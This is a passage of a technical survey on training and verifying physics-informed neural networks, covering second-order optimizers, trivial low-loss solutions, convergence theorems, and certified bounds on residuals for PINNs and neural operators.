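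They compared three training methods. Adam, a common form of gradient descent, adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of recent gradients. L-BFGS also estimates the curvature of the loss from how the gradient changed over the last 100 steps. The third runs Adam first, then switches to L-BFGS.

The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measure the loss's curvature in different directions. After training with the third method, the largest estimated eigenvalues were above $10^3$ for the reaction problem, $10^4$ for convection and $10^5$ for the wave, while many others were close to zero. The differential-equation part of the loss was more ill-conditioned than the parts for the initial and boundary conditions. Rescaling the problem with L-BFGS's estimate of the curvature reduced the largest eigenvalues by a factor of at least 1,000.

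The next table gives the relative error, which is the typical error divided by the typical size of the exact solution.

| Training method | Convection | Reaction | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 6.0% | 2.1% | 34.9% |
| L-BFGS | 0.83% | 3.8% | 33.5% |
| Adam, then L-BFGS | 0.42% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Adam, then L-BFGS, then NysNewton-CG | 0.19% | 0.99% | 1.3% |

The first three rows show each method's best result over all four widths, so they may compare networks of different sizes. L-BFGS alone barely improves on Adam for the wave problem and does worse on the reaction problem. Rathore and colleagues suggest that L-BFGS tends to stop at saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum, and that running Adam first avoids them.

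The last row is more informative because it continues the runs in the row above, with the same networks and training points. The last row uses NysNewton-CG, a new method that repeatedly builds a quadratic model of the loss from its curvature and steps towards that model's minimum. On the wave problem, it reduced the loss from 0.00112 to 0.000061. This network can therefore reach a loss of 0.000061 or lower, so at least 94% of the loss remaining after L-BFGS was due to incomplete training. The same calculation gives at least 93% for the other two problems.

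The error in the solution fell by factors of 1.9 to 4.3, less than the loss did, partly because the error tends to scale with the square root of the loss. On the convection problem, for example, a loss of $10^{-3}$ goes with an error of about 10%, and a loss of $10^{-5}$ with an error of about 1%.

L-BFGS stopped making progress before its iterations ran out, although the gradient was still around $10^{-2}$ or $10^{-3}$. On the convection and wave problems, it failed to find an acceptable step length, even though many existed along the direction it was searching. A flat loss curve may therefore show only that the training method is stuck. On the wave problem, however, continuing with NysNewton-CG took 29 seconds per step, compared with 0.09 seconds for L-BFGS, so the 2,000 steps the experiment allowed would take about 16 hours.

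### Wrong solutions with almost no loss

In some runs on the convection and reaction problems, the loss was close to zero but the relative error was close to 100%. The networks matched the starting values and then returned almost zero over the rest of the domain. Any constant satisfies the convection equation exactly, and zero satisfies the reaction equation, so the residual was almost zero at most points. Rathore and colleagues cite Rohrhofer and colleagues (2023), who showed that training can settle on such trivial solutions.

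The exact solution of the reaction problem starts above zero everywhere and grows. A network that starts at the same values and drops to zero must violate the equation badly during the drop, and its loss can stay small only if few or no training points fall there. A better optimizer would not fix such a network, because its loss is already close to the minimum. Rathore and colleagues suggest reweighting the terms in the loss so that errors in the initial and boundary conditions add more to it.

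### The Gauss–Newton step and damping

The most accurate recent PINNs use versions of the Gauss–Newton method, which relies on the loss being a sum of squares. Let the vector $r$ contain the residuals at all the training points, and let the matrix $J$ contain their derivatives with respect to the weights. If the weights change by a small amount $p$, the residuals become approximately $r + Jp$. Finding the $p$ that makes $\|r + Jp\|^2$ smallest is a linear problem, like fitting a polynomial, and a computer can solve it directly:

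$$J^{\mathsf T}J\,p = -J^{\mathsf T}r.$$

The method then recomputes $r$ and $J$ at the new weights and repeats. In the two-weight model, the residuals are linear in the weights, so one step gives the correct answer whatever the condition number.

In a real network, the linear approximation holds only close to the current weights, and some directions are so flat that the formula would produce an enormous step. Damping prevents this by adding a positive number $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the matrix:

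$$(J^{\mathsf T}J + \lambda I)\,p = -J^{\mathsf T}r.$$

As long as the linear approximation holds, a damped step multiplies the residual in a direction with curvature $s$ by $\lambda/(s+\lambda)$. The flat direction of the two-weight model has $s = 1$. With $\lambda = 100$, 99% of the residual in that direction remains after each step, so a tenfold reduction takes about 230 steps. With $\lambda = 0.01$, only 1% remains after one step. An accurate solution therefore requires as little damping as the linear approximation allows.

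Rounding also matters, because multiplying $J^{\mathsf T}$ by $J$ squares the condition number of $J$. A condition number of $10^4$ becomes $10^8$, which is more than single-precision arithmetic can resolve. Well-written programs therefore factorize $J$ instead of forming the product.

### Solutions close to machine precision

Webb, Jerad and Cartis (2026), in *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, make Gauss–Newton steps practical by compressing $J$. For a network with 11,285 weights and about 49,000 training points, they randomly combine the rows and columns of $J$ into a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, which a graphics processor can factorize at every iteration.

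They also choose the damping in an unusual way. At each iteration they try 24 step lengths and look for one at which the loss falls by a chosen fraction of the decrease that the linear model predicts. They start with a fraction of 0.075, which permits long steps and little damping, though the loss falls slowly. When the damping stops decreasing, they raise the fraction to 0.5 and the loss drops quickly. They argue that reducing the loss as fast as possible from the start can lead the network into a region with no accurate solution nearby.

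On the Burgers equation with a viscosity of 0.01, this method reached a relative error of $8\times10^{-14}$. It took 331 iterations, about 260 of them to reduce the damping, and just under six minutes on one graphics processor. The best earlier result in Webb and colleagues' comparison, by Kiyani and colleagues (2025), had an error of $1.6\times10^{-8}$. A much smaller network with 1,447 weights reached $4.8\times10^{-7}$ in single precision in about ten seconds. Since this equation has no convenient exact solution, they measured the errors against a conventional spectral solver with tolerances of $10^{-15}$.

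Webb and colleagues' result for fluid flow was less accurate. They solved the Navier–Stokes equations for a square cavity with a moving lid, with a relative error of $1.1\times10^{-4}$ in the velocity, compared with $1.4\times10^{-2}$ for the earlier method they cite. They could not reduce the damping nearly as far as on most of the other problems. They suggest that the remaining difficulty comes from the PINN loss itself, which has to balance the momentum equations, the incompressibility condition and the boundary conditions.

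Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, searched for solutions of fluid equations that become infinite in a finite time, but only from exactly tuned starting conditions. They needed high accuracy because a computer-assisted proof that such a solution exists can require an approximate solution with an extremely small residual.

For one solution of a simplified one-dimensional model, a Gauss–Newton method reduced the largest residual on a dense grid to about $10^{-8}$ in 50,000 iterations, which took about three hours on one GPU. Adam followed by L-BFGS was slower and less accurate. Adding a second network, trained to correct the first network's remaining error, reduced the largest residual to about $10^{-13}$. These residuals are not directly comparable with the solution errors that Webb and colleagues report.

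### Were earlier networks too small or badly trained?

If a network with 1,447 weights has an error of $4.8\times10^{-7}$, its architecture can represent the solution at least that accurately. A larger error in another network of the same design must then come from something other than the architecture's capacity. This is some evidence that earlier PINNs stopped improving because they were poorly trained rather than too small, but it does not rule out capacity as the limit for networks of a different design or for a harder equation.

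To measure how much training contributes to the error, an experiment has to change the training and keep the network fixed. Only some published comparisons do this.

| Comparison | Network held fixed? | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Rathore and colleagues, wave: continue with NysNewton-CG | Yes | Error from 5.5% to 1.3% |
| Webb and colleagues, cavity flow: compress $J$ less | Yes | Error from 0.063% to 0.011% |
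| Webb and colleagues, Burgers: compare with the earlier published figure | No | Error from $1.6\times10^{-8}$ to $8\times10^{-14}$ |
| Webb and colleagues, Burgers: single to double precision | No | Error from $4.8\times10^{-7}$ to $8\times10^{-14}$ |
| Wang and colleagues: add a second network | No | Largest residual from about $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-13}$ |

When the network was held fixed, changes to the training reduced the error by a factor of about four to six, or about two if the convection and reaction problems are included. The improvements of five or more orders of magnitude all come from comparisons that did not isolate the effect of training. Webb and colleagues took the earlier Burgers figure from a published paper and did not rerun that method on their own network. Their network also uses sine functions instead of tanh and satisfies the periodic boundary conditions automatically,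 both of which may help. The comparison between the two precisions does not isolate that effect either, because the double-precision network had almost eight times as many weights.

Once training is good enough, however, the size or design of the network can become the limit again. Wang and colleagues could not get below about $10^{-8}$ on that problem through better training alone, but they did after adding a second network.

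The evidence supports only the claim that poor training probably explains most of the error in small PINNs that solve smooth, low-dimensional problems to a few digits of accuracy. For the cavity flow, better training removed some of the error, but the experiments do not show whether the remaining 0.011% comes from the network, the loss or the training.

### What the convergence proofs assume

Theory partly explains why second-order training works. Rathore and colleagues analyse a method that starts with gradient descent and then switches to damped Newton steps. After the switch, each step reduces the loss to at most two thirds of its previous value, whatever the condition number, so a millionfold reduction takes about 35 steps. The proof assumes that the network can reach zero loss and that, in a region around the starting weights, the gradient is zero only where the loss is zero, so training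 cannot get stuck there. An engineer cannot easily check this for a particular network.

Riedl, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2026), in *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, removed the assumption about the starting region. They proved that damped Newton and Gauss–Newton training both drive the residual to zero in the limit of an infinitely wide network. Their conditions are still far from ordinary practice:

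- The equation is linear and second-order, and it has a sufficiently regular solution on a domain with a smooth boundary. A square or a cube does not qualify.
- The network has one hidden layer and satisfies the boundary conditions automatically.
- The loss is the exact integral of the squared residual over the whole domain, so there is no sampling error.
- The width goes to infinity first, and only then does the number of training steps.

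For a fixed number of training steps, a wide network stays close to the infinitely wide one. With the best choice of scaling, the difference shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons, so halving it takes 16 times as many neurons. The order of the limits in width and training time matters because the constant in this bound depends on the number of steps. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that any particular finite network will converge if it is trained for long enough.

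The proof also gives no overall rate of convergence. In the infinite network, a full step multiplies each component of the residual by $\gamma/(\gamma+s)$, the same factor as in the damped step above, where $\gamma$ is the damping and $s$ measures how strongly training acts on that component. Any fixed number of components can shrink quickly if $\gamma$ is small, but there may be infinitely many others with smaller and smaller $s$, which shrink more slowly. Showing that a vanishing residual leads to the correct solution requires a further assumption about the stability of the equation.

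None of the benchmark problems that Webb and colleagues solved meets all of these conditions. For example, the Burgers and Navier–Stokes equations are nonlinear, and the Poisson problems are set on squares and cubes. The theorem makes the good results less surprising, but it cannot be used to estimate their error.

### Estimating the optimization error in practice

Without a usable theorem, an engineer can estimate the optimization error experimentally by changing only the training method. *Adjoint Method versus Physics-Informed Neural Networks in PDE-Constrained Inverse Problems* (2026) describes a careful test of this kind. The test retrains a PINN for the Burgers equation, replacing SSBroyden, which estimates the curvature, with two first-order methods, Adam and SOAP. The network, training points, data and precision stay the same.

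The test also tunes the initial learning rate, which sets the step size, separately for each first-order method, and reduces the rate whenever 5,000 steps bring no improvement. Training ends only when the rate has fallen to five millionths of its initial value. With a fixed number of steps, one method might do worse only because its training stopped too early.

For a single PINN, a practical version of the test would be:

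1. Train the network until the loss stops falling. Record the loss, the size of the gradient and the quantity of interest.
2. Continue from the same weights with a stronger method, such as damped Gauss–Newton, without changing the network, the training points or the weights in the loss.
3. If the first stage used single precision, continue in double precision as well, as a separate run, to find out how much rounding contributes.
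4. Take the change in the quantity of interest as an estimate of the optimization error in the first network, and use the better-trained network from then on.

On the wave problem, extra training reduced the relative error from 5.52% to 1.27%. By the triangle inequality, the networks before and after that training must differ by between 4.25% and 6.79% of the size of the solution. An engineer who did not know the exact solution could measure this difference and use it to estimate the first network's error to within about 25%. On the reaction problem, where the error only halved, the difference could be anywhere from 0.9% to 2.9% for a true error of 1.9%. As in a grid study, the estimate is good only if the second answer is much better than the first.

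The procedure does not give an equally good estimate for the second network, so the engineer has only the bound from its loss and a stability constant. The engineer could continue with a third method, but would eventually run out of stronger methods.

A weak second training method can also give false reassurance. When Rathore and colleagues continued their runs with plain gradient descent, the loss and the error stayed the same to three digits on all three problems. Someone relying on that test would have estimated the optimization error as almost zero, even though NysNewton-CG could still remove at least 93% of the loss. Agreement between two training methods is therefore informative only if the second can make progress in the flat directions.

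Network size limits the choice of second method. The networks in these studies mostly have thousands or tens of thousands of weights, and methods that store a full curvature matrix soon become impractical for larger ones. *Adjoint Method versus Physics-Informed Neural Networks in PDE-Constrained Inverse Problems* notes that SSBroyden would be too computationally demanding for much larger networks, which would need a method that uses less memory.

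Some errors go undetected even with an excellent optimizer. Two methods can settle on the same trivial solution, with almost no loss but an error near 100%. Because both runs use the same architecture and training points, a network that is too small or trained on too few points can also pass the test. Webb and colleagues met a related problem with the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which they solved in 16 successive time intervals. In the later intervals, the loss could keep falling without the solution improving, because each interval started from the slightly wrong result of the one before. A PINN with a mistake in its equation could also pass the test, as faulty solvers did in Dovelos's grid study.

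## Can the equation residual be bounded everywhere, not only at sampled points?

*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for the largest residual of a PINN that another group had published. The network solves the diffusion–sorption equation, which describes a pollutant spreading through groundwater while the soil absorbs part of it. The largest squared residual was 0.0011 at 10,000 random points and 21.09 at a million points.

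A narrow spike in the residual would explain the difference. If the residual is large on only one part in 100,000 of the domain, 10,000 random points miss that part about 90% of the time, while a million points almost always hit it. The spike also barely changes the average squared residual, since a squared residual of 21 in that region adds only about 0.0002. Taking more samples makes missing a spike less likely but cannot rule it out, because the residual can have a spike narrow enough to fit between the samples.

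Bound propagation computes upper and lower limits that the residual cannot cross anywhere in a region, including between the sampled points. For small networks the limits can be tight enough to use, but the calculation took between three days and four weeks for the four PINNs that Eiras and colleagues tested.

### Bounding a network's output over a region

The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces every number in the network's calculation with an interval and works through the network layer by layer. To add two intervals, it adds their lower ends and adds their upper ends. When it subtracts one interval from another, the new lower end is the first interval's lower end minus the second's upper end, and the new upper end is the first's upper end minus the second's lower end.

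Take a network with one input and two neurons, each with the ReLU activation, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x+1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x), \qquad u = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

As $x$ goes from $-1$ to $1$, the output $u$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. IBP bounds $h_1$ between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1, so it bounds $u$ between $0-2=-2$ and $2-0=2$. These bounds are correct, but the interval is four times as wide as the true range. The upper bound combines $h_1 = 2$, which occurs only at $x = 1$, with $h_2 = 0$, which requires $x \le 0$.

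CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids much of this by bounding each neuron between two straight lines instead of two constants. The first neuron needs no approximation, because it equals $x+1$ over the whole range. The second lies below the line $(x+1)/2$, which joins its two end values, and above any line $\alpha x$ with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines gives

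$$(x+1) - 2\cdot\tfrac{x+1}{2} \;\le\; u \;\le\; (x+1) - 2\alpha x.$$

The left side is 0. With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, the right side reaches 2 at one end of the range, but with $\alpha = \tfrac12$ it is 1 everywhere, so the limits are exactly 0 and 1. The α-CROWN method searches for good slopes automatically.

Splitting the region also tightens the bounds. On the right half, from 0 to 1, both neurons are linear, so CROWN is exact whatever the slope. IBP still returns limits of $-1$ and 2 there. If we cut that half into pieces of width $w$, IBP overshoots by $w$ at each end, so we need 1,000 pieces to get within 0.001 of the exact limits.

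PINNs usually have tanh activations, which are curved, so CROWN is not exact for them either. But the gap between a smooth curve and the line joining two of its points shrinks with the square of the distance between those points. Halving a piece therefore cuts CROWN's error to about a quarter, but IBP's only to about half.

### Bounding the derivatives and the residual

A residual contains derivatives of the network, which CROWN does not bound. Eiras and colleagues extended it in a method they named ∂-CROWN. Let $y^{(k)}$ be the inputs to the activation $\sigma$ in layer $k$, let $z^{(k)} = \sigma(y^{(k)})$ be the outputs, and let $W^{(k)}$ be the weights. For a rectangle of places and times, the method goes through these steps:

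1. Run CROWN to find linear functions of place and time that bound every $y^{(k)}$ and the output $u$.
2. Bound the first derivatives. By the chain rule, $\partial z^{(k)} = \sigma'(y^{(k)})\,W^{(k)}\,\partial z^{(k-1)}$. The method bounds $\sigma'$ between two lines and inserts the limits on $y^{(k)}$ from step 1.
3. Bound the second derivatives in the same way, using $\partial^2 z^{(k)} = \sigma''(y^{(k)})\,(W^{(k)}\partial z^{(k-1)})^2 + \sigma'(y^{(k)})\,W^{(k)}\,\partial^2 z^{(k-1)}$.
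4. Combine the limits on $u$ and its derivatives according to the formula for the residual.
5. Find the largest and smallest values of the resulting linear functions, which always lie at corners of the rectangle.

Steps 2 to 4 all involve products of two uncertain quantities, such as the term $u\,u_x$ in the Burgers equation, where $u_x$ is the derivative of $u$ in space. A product is not linear, so the method replaces it with linear limits known as McCormick envelopes. If $p$ is at least $p_L$ and $q$ is at least $q_L$, then $(p-p_L)(q-q_L)$ cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

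$$pq \;\ge\; p_L\,q + q_L\,p - p_L\,q_L,$$

and the right side is linear in $p$ and $q$. The other combinations of end values give a second lower limit and two upper limits.

Suppose that $u$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $u_x$ between $-2$ and $-1$. The envelope gives the lower bound $u\,u_x \ge 0.4\,u_x - 2u + 0.8$. The gap between the bound and the true product is largest at $u = 0.6$ and $u_x = -1$, where the bound is $-0.8$ and the product is $-0.6$. This largest gap equals the product of the two widths, here $0.2 \times 1$, so halving both widths cuts it to a quarter.

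Linear bounds are useful because the terms of a residual should nearly cancel. Suppose the time derivative $u_t$ lies between 1 and 2, and $u\,u_x$ lies between $-2$ and $-1$. Interval arithmetic can only place their sum between $-1$ and 1, even if the sum is zero at every point. Linear bounds partly capture how both terms vary with position and time, so they preserve some of the cancellation.

To save time, steps 2 and 3 reuse the limits from earlier steps instead of tracing every quantity back to the input. The work for one derivative then grows with the number of layers instead of with its square. Eiras and colleagues gave three methods 10,000 seconds each to bound the squared residual of a PINN for the Burgers equation. ∂-CROWN produced an upper limit of 13, LiRPA (a general-purpose version of CROWN) produced 178, and IBP produced 2,780. Even the lowest of these was about 700 times the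 largest value found at a million sampled points, which was 0.018.

The remedy is to split more where it helps most. The algorithm first samples the residual to estimate its true range. It then repeatedly picks the rectangle whose certified limit is furthest outside that range, cuts it into four and bounds each quarter. The samples only guide the choice of rectangle, so the result holds even if they miss a spike. With equal cuts everywhere, the Burgers limit after about 10,000 seconds would have been 151 instead of 13.

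### Certified bounds for four equations

A small residual is not enough for a PINN to be right, since zero satisfies many equations. Eiras and colleagues therefore set three conditions, which have to hold over the whole continuous domain:

- The squared difference from the prescribed starting values is at most $\delta_0$.
- The squared mismatch with the boundary conditions is at most $\delta_b$.
- The squared residual is at most $\varepsilon$.

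A certificate gives values for $\delta_0$, $\delta_b$ and $\varepsilon$, and the engineer decides whether they are small enough. The method used 5,000 splits for the initial and boundary conditions. Most of these bounds took less than ten minutes to compute, and the slowest took 40. All were within a factor of about 14 of the sampled maximum. The residual was much harder to bound and took two million splits for each equation on a laptop processor.

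| Equation | Largest squared residual at 10⁴ points | At 10⁶ points | Certified upper bound | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.00123 | 0.0180 | 0.103 | 2.8×10⁵ s (3 days) |
| Schrödinger | 0.000728 | 0.000767 | 0.00555 | 1.2×10⁶ s (14 days) |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 6.7×10⁵ s (8 days) |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.00110 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 2.4×10⁶ s (28 days) |

The true maximum must lie between the sampled maximum, taken over a million points, and the certified bound. The two differ by about 1% for diffusion–sorption and for the Allen–Cahn equation, which models the separation of phases in an alloy. For the other two equations, the bound is six or seven times the sampled maximum.

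The bounds look tightest for the worst networks. Measured on the residual rather than its square, the gap between the bound and the sampled maximum is about 0.01 for Allen–Cahn, 0.03 for diffusion–sorption, 0.05 for Schrödinger and 0.19 for Burgers. A gap of 0.03 is small relative to a residual of 4.6. For a network as accurate as those of Webb and colleagues, a gap of that size would probably make up almost the whole bound, so the certificate could not distinguish an excellent network from a mediocre one.

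The bounds work well for detecting bad networks. Compared with a conventional solver, the Allen–Cahn network was off by as much as 0.86 on a solution that runs from $-1$ to 1, although its mean error was only 0.008. The diffusion–sorption network was off by up to 0.99 on a solution between 0 and 1. But sampling a million points, which takes a fraction of a second for a network of this size, had already exposed both failures, and the certificates added assurance that nothing much worse remained.

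The certificate for the diffusion–sorption problem took 28 days to compute. According to Eiras and colleagues, a conventional solver needs about 60 seconds for the same problem, so it could have run roughly 40,000 times in that period.

Tightening the Burgers bound further would take many more splits. Going from 130,000 splits to two million, about 15 times as many, reduced the gap without squares from 3.5 to 0.19, or by a factor of 19. This is close to the reduction expected if the error falls with the square of a rectangle's width, since 15 times as many rectangles are each about a quarter as wide. If the trend continued, reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about two months on the same laptop.

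In this sense, a certificate brings back a grid that an engineer can refine. Refining it tightens the bounds on the residual at a predictable rate but does not change the network or its error.

### Why deeper networks and higher derivatives are harder

Each layer's linear limits are slightly too wide, and the next layer starts from those widened limits. If every layer overestimated the range of its outputs by 20%, the limits would be about 4 times as wide as they should be after 8 layers and about 18 times after 16. The growth is less regular in real networks, but Eiras and colleagues note that the limits from this kind of verification method generally loosen as networks get deeper.

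The residual behaves like a much deeper network than the one that computes $u$, because the bounds on $u$ feed into those on the first derivatives, which feed into those on the second derivatives. Each derivative also adds more products, each of which needs an envelope. Eiras and colleagues therefore expect looser bounds for equations with derivatives above second order, although the method could in theory be extended to them.

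Differentiation also makes a function vary more across the same piece. Over a short distance $w$, the function $\sin 10x$ changes by at most $10w$, but its second derivative, $-100\sin 10x$, can change by $1{,}000w$. An interval method would need pieces 100 times narrower to bound the second derivative with the same absolute accuracy.

The number of dimensions is another obstacle. All four test problems have one space dimension plus time. Two million splits leave about six million rectangles, equivalent to a grid with some 2,450 pieces on each side. Covering three space dimensions plus time equally finely would take about $4\times10^{13}$ pieces. Concentrating the splits where they help would reduce that number, but probably not enough to make the present method practical.

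The training method can also affect the certified residual. Eiras and colleagues trained another Burgers network with a method that searches near each training point for a point with a larger residual and trains on that instead. The certified squared residual fell from 0.103 to 0.024, using 125,000 splits instead of two million. The bound on the error in the starting values rose from about 0.000003 to 0.000008 but remained very small.

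### Other ways to enclose a PINN's residual

In one dimension, plain interval arithmetic can be enough. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) uses it to bound the residual of a small PINN for the equation $-u'' = f$ on $[0, 1]$. Training stopped at a loss of 0.00037, which corresponds to a typical residual of about 0.019 at the 50 training points. The paper divided the domain into 10,000 pieces and obtained tight bounds on the residual across them. The residual stayed within about 0.03 of zero over the interior but rose steeply at both ends, which the average loss did not show.

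Some error bounds, such as the coercivity bound of Zeinhofer and colleagues, depend on the mean squared residual rather than its maximum, and a narrow spike barely changes that mean. In *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026) developed a method for certifying such averages. It divides the domain into boxes and uses interval arithmetic to bound the network and its first and second derivatives on each box. It then multiplies the resulting upper and lower limits by the size of the box and adds the results across all boxes to enclose the integral.

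The method then refines the boxes that contribute most to the remaining gap, a strategy taken from finite element software. Gründler and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks by at least a constant factor with each round. They tested the method in one and two dimensions, including on a PINN. For a network with a spike like the one in the diffusion–sorption example, a certified average could be small and useful even though the certified maximum is enormous.

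Another approach gives up the grid-free network. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an ordinary PINN can change between its training points without changing the sampled loss. The paper therefore certifies only networks whose output is piecewise linear on a mesh. The residual then comes from a finite system of equations, so a computer can check every entry. The discretization error can still be large when this residual is small, so the mesh must also be fine enough.

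### Certifying a neural operator between its grid points

Neural operators pose a further problem because they take whole functions as input. Each layer of a Fourier neural operator combines a pointwise calculation with a weighted integral over the input function, with weights built from a limited number of Fourier frequencies. Software replaces the integral with a sum over grid points. An ordinary verification program bounds that sum, which can differ from the integral.

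Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, give an example with eight grid points. The input is $a(x) = \sin 2\pi x$, and the perturbation is

$$r(x) = 0.1\,(1 - \cos 16\pi x).$$

The cosine is exactly 1 at the grid points $0, \tfrac18, \tfrac28, \dots$, so the perturbation is zero there. A program that uses only those eight values gets the same numbers with and without the perturbation, so it wrongly rules out any change in the output. Between the grid points, the perturbation rises to 0.2, and its average is 0.1. The operator in the example keeps the average of its input, halves the lowest frequency and removes all the others, so its true output shifts by 0.1 at every point.

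To avoid this error, Hsiang and colleagues bound the integrals themselves. They divide the domain into cells and apply Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a rule that estimates an integral from a few well-chosen points. A numerical program would normally ignore the remaining error, but here the method adds an upper limit on it to the bounds. For smooth activations such as tanh, with $n$ points in a cell of half-width $h$, the error is at most

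$$\tfrac{16}{3}\,h\,M\,4^{-2n},$$

where $M$ is a limit on the size of the integrand in a disk around the cell in the complex plane. With ten points, the factor $4^{-2n}$ is about $10^{-12}$. ReLU has a kink, so this formula does not apply to it. The method then uses only a limit on the slope, and the error falls in proportion to the number of cells. With about a million cells on a line of length 1 and a slope of at most 1, it is roughly $10^{-7}$.

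Derivatives in the Fourier layers are relatively simple, because differentiating the integral only requires differentiating the known weights inside it. The activations need the chain rule, as in ∂-CROWN. But a PINN's inputs are position and time, so ∂-CROWN has to propagate bounds for a whole rectangle of inputs through the network. A neural operator's input is one fixed function, so interval propagation over very small cells is accurate enough.

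In two dimensions, small enough cells would take too much memory, so Hsiang and colleagues store more about each one. For every intermediate function or derivative $f$ on a cell with centre $(x_0, y_0)$, they find numbers $c$, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $r$ such that, everywhere in the cell,

$$\big|\,f(x,y) - c - s_1(x-x_0) - s_2(y-y_0)\,\big| \le r.$$

This is a first-order Taylor model, with a central value $c$, two slopes $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a remainder $r$. When two terms with opposite slopes are added, the slopes cancel and only the remainders accumulate. Since $r$ shrinks with the square of the cell width, halving the width cuts $r$ to about a quarter.

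Hsiang and colleagues measured how much keeping such information helps in a related task, bounding how far an operator's output can move when its input changes slightly. For a two-dimensional Poisson problem, plain intervals gave a range of 0.13. Tracking both the variation across each cell and the linear response to the input change reduced the range to 0.00046. Tracking only one of them left it above 0.04.

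They then certified the residuals of four small operators, each for one fixed input, on a single data-centre GPU. The residuals are not squared, and the width is the certified upper limit minus the lower one.

| Equation | Quantity | Certified upper bound | Width | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | Largest residual | 0.1105 | 0.00001 | 29 s |
| Helmholtz, one dimension | Largest residual | 0.2833 | 0.0006 | 38 s |
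| Poisson, two dimensions | Largest residual | 2.935 | 0.0011 | 533 s |
| Burgers | Root-mean-square residual | 0.2703 | 0.0035 | 378 s |

The widths are all small compared with the bounds, so the bounds reflect the networks' actual residuals rather than looseness in the method. For example, the largest residual of the two-dimensional Poisson operator is certainly between 2.933 and 2.935. Whether a residual of this size is acceptable depends on how residuals relate to solution errors for that equation.

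The run times are not evidence that this method is thousands of times faster than ∂-CROWN. The operators have one or two Fourier layers, while the Burgers PINN of Eiras and colleagues has eight hidden layers. The operators were bounded on a data-centre GPU, which is much faster than the laptop processor used for ∂-CROWN. This method's Burgers figure is also an average, which is easier to bound than a maximum.

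Each certificate covers a single input function, just as solution verification covers a single simulation. But people use neural operators for their speed, and a conventional solver could probably solve any of these four small problems in less time than it takes to compute the certificate. Certifying every prediction would therefore make little sense here, although an engineer might certify a few important ones.

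### The maximum temperature in a weather forecast

Hsiang and colleagues also applied their method to a much larger network, a spherical Fourier neural operator with 572.5 million parameters that forecasts global weather six hours ahead. It predicts 73 atmospheric variables at grid points a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km from north to south. They asked for the highest temperature it predicted anywhere in a rectangle around California at 5 p.m. on 15 July 2023.

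The highest value sampled from the forecast was 47.194°C. The certified upper limit for the whole region, including between grid points, was 47.240°C, and the certified interval was 0.0396°C wide. The calculation took 3.64 hours on one GPU. So even for a network of this size, hidden spikes between grid points can be ruled out, at least for one quantity and one input.

The limit applies only to the network's prediction, so the certificate would be just as valid if the forecast were five degrees too low. A residual would test the prediction more directly, but nobody can certify one for this model. A residual needs a closed-form equation that the output is supposed to satisfy. The weather model learned from ERA5, a historical record of the atmosphere, and Hsiang and colleagues know of no such equation for its predictions. The model also moves ahead six hours at a time, so its output does not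 include the time derivatives that an equation for changing weather would contain.

The certificate also requires an input function defined everywhere on the globe, but ERA5 contains values only on a grid. Hsiang and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth function made of spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere, up to degree 239. Its shortest waves are about 170 km long, so it cannot capture all the detail in a 28 km grid. The certified limit holds for this smooth input, and filling the gaps between grid points differently could give a different maximum.

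They did not certify how the weather model responds to errors in its input. For a range of possible inputs, their bounds widen exponentially with the number of layers, and this model has eight. For a single fixed input, the bounds widen much more slowly.

### Rounding errors and mistakes in the program

A proof about real numbers does not automatically hold for a computer, which rounds nearly every result. The tutorial example in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* uses outward rounding, which always rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the interval still contains the exact value.

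The function-space method does not cover rounding error. In one test, Hsiang and colleagues report bounds $1.7\times10^{-187}$ apart, but double-precision arithmetic has only 16 digits, so that figure can only describe the error of the quadrature formula, not of the computed number. They compared their method with Arb, a library that does account for rounding. Arb was about as fast on the one-dimensional problems, but on a two-dimensional one it would have taken an estimated five to six days, while their method took 25 seconds.

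Ordinary rounding is unlikely to matter for a residual of 0.27 with a width of 0.0035. It could matter for a network trained close to machine precision, or for a computer-assisted proof of the kind Wang and colleagues had in mind, which fails if a bound is wrong by even a tiny amount.

A more ordinary danger is a mistake in the verification program. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses this with Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The user first obtains proven bounds on $u$, $u_t$, $u_x$ and $u_{xx}$ over a region. Interval arithmetic then combines them, using the formula for the residual, into a bound on the residual, and Lean checks that this bound is below the chosen tolerance. Only the formula changes from one equation to another, so the rest of the proof can be reused. Lean cannot check that the formula matches the intended equation, so the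 user must enter it correctly.

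## When does a small residual guarantee an accurate solution?

Multiplying a bound on a network's residual by the equation's stability constant gives a bound on the solution's error. Suppose bound propagation has shown that the residual is below 0.11 everywhere. For one simple equation, the stability constant is about 1/8, so the solution is guaranteed to be correct to within 0.014. For another, the constant is about 64, which guarantees only that the error is below 7.

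An engineer can sometimes avoid needing a stability constant, either by solving an extra equation for the error or by having the network output two related fields whose mismatch directly bounds the error.

### The error equation

Write a linear equation as $Tu = f$, where $u$ is the exact solution. A network's output $u_\theta$ satisfies it only up to the residual $r$, so $Tu_\theta = f + r$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

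$$Te = r, \qquad e = u_\theta - u.$$

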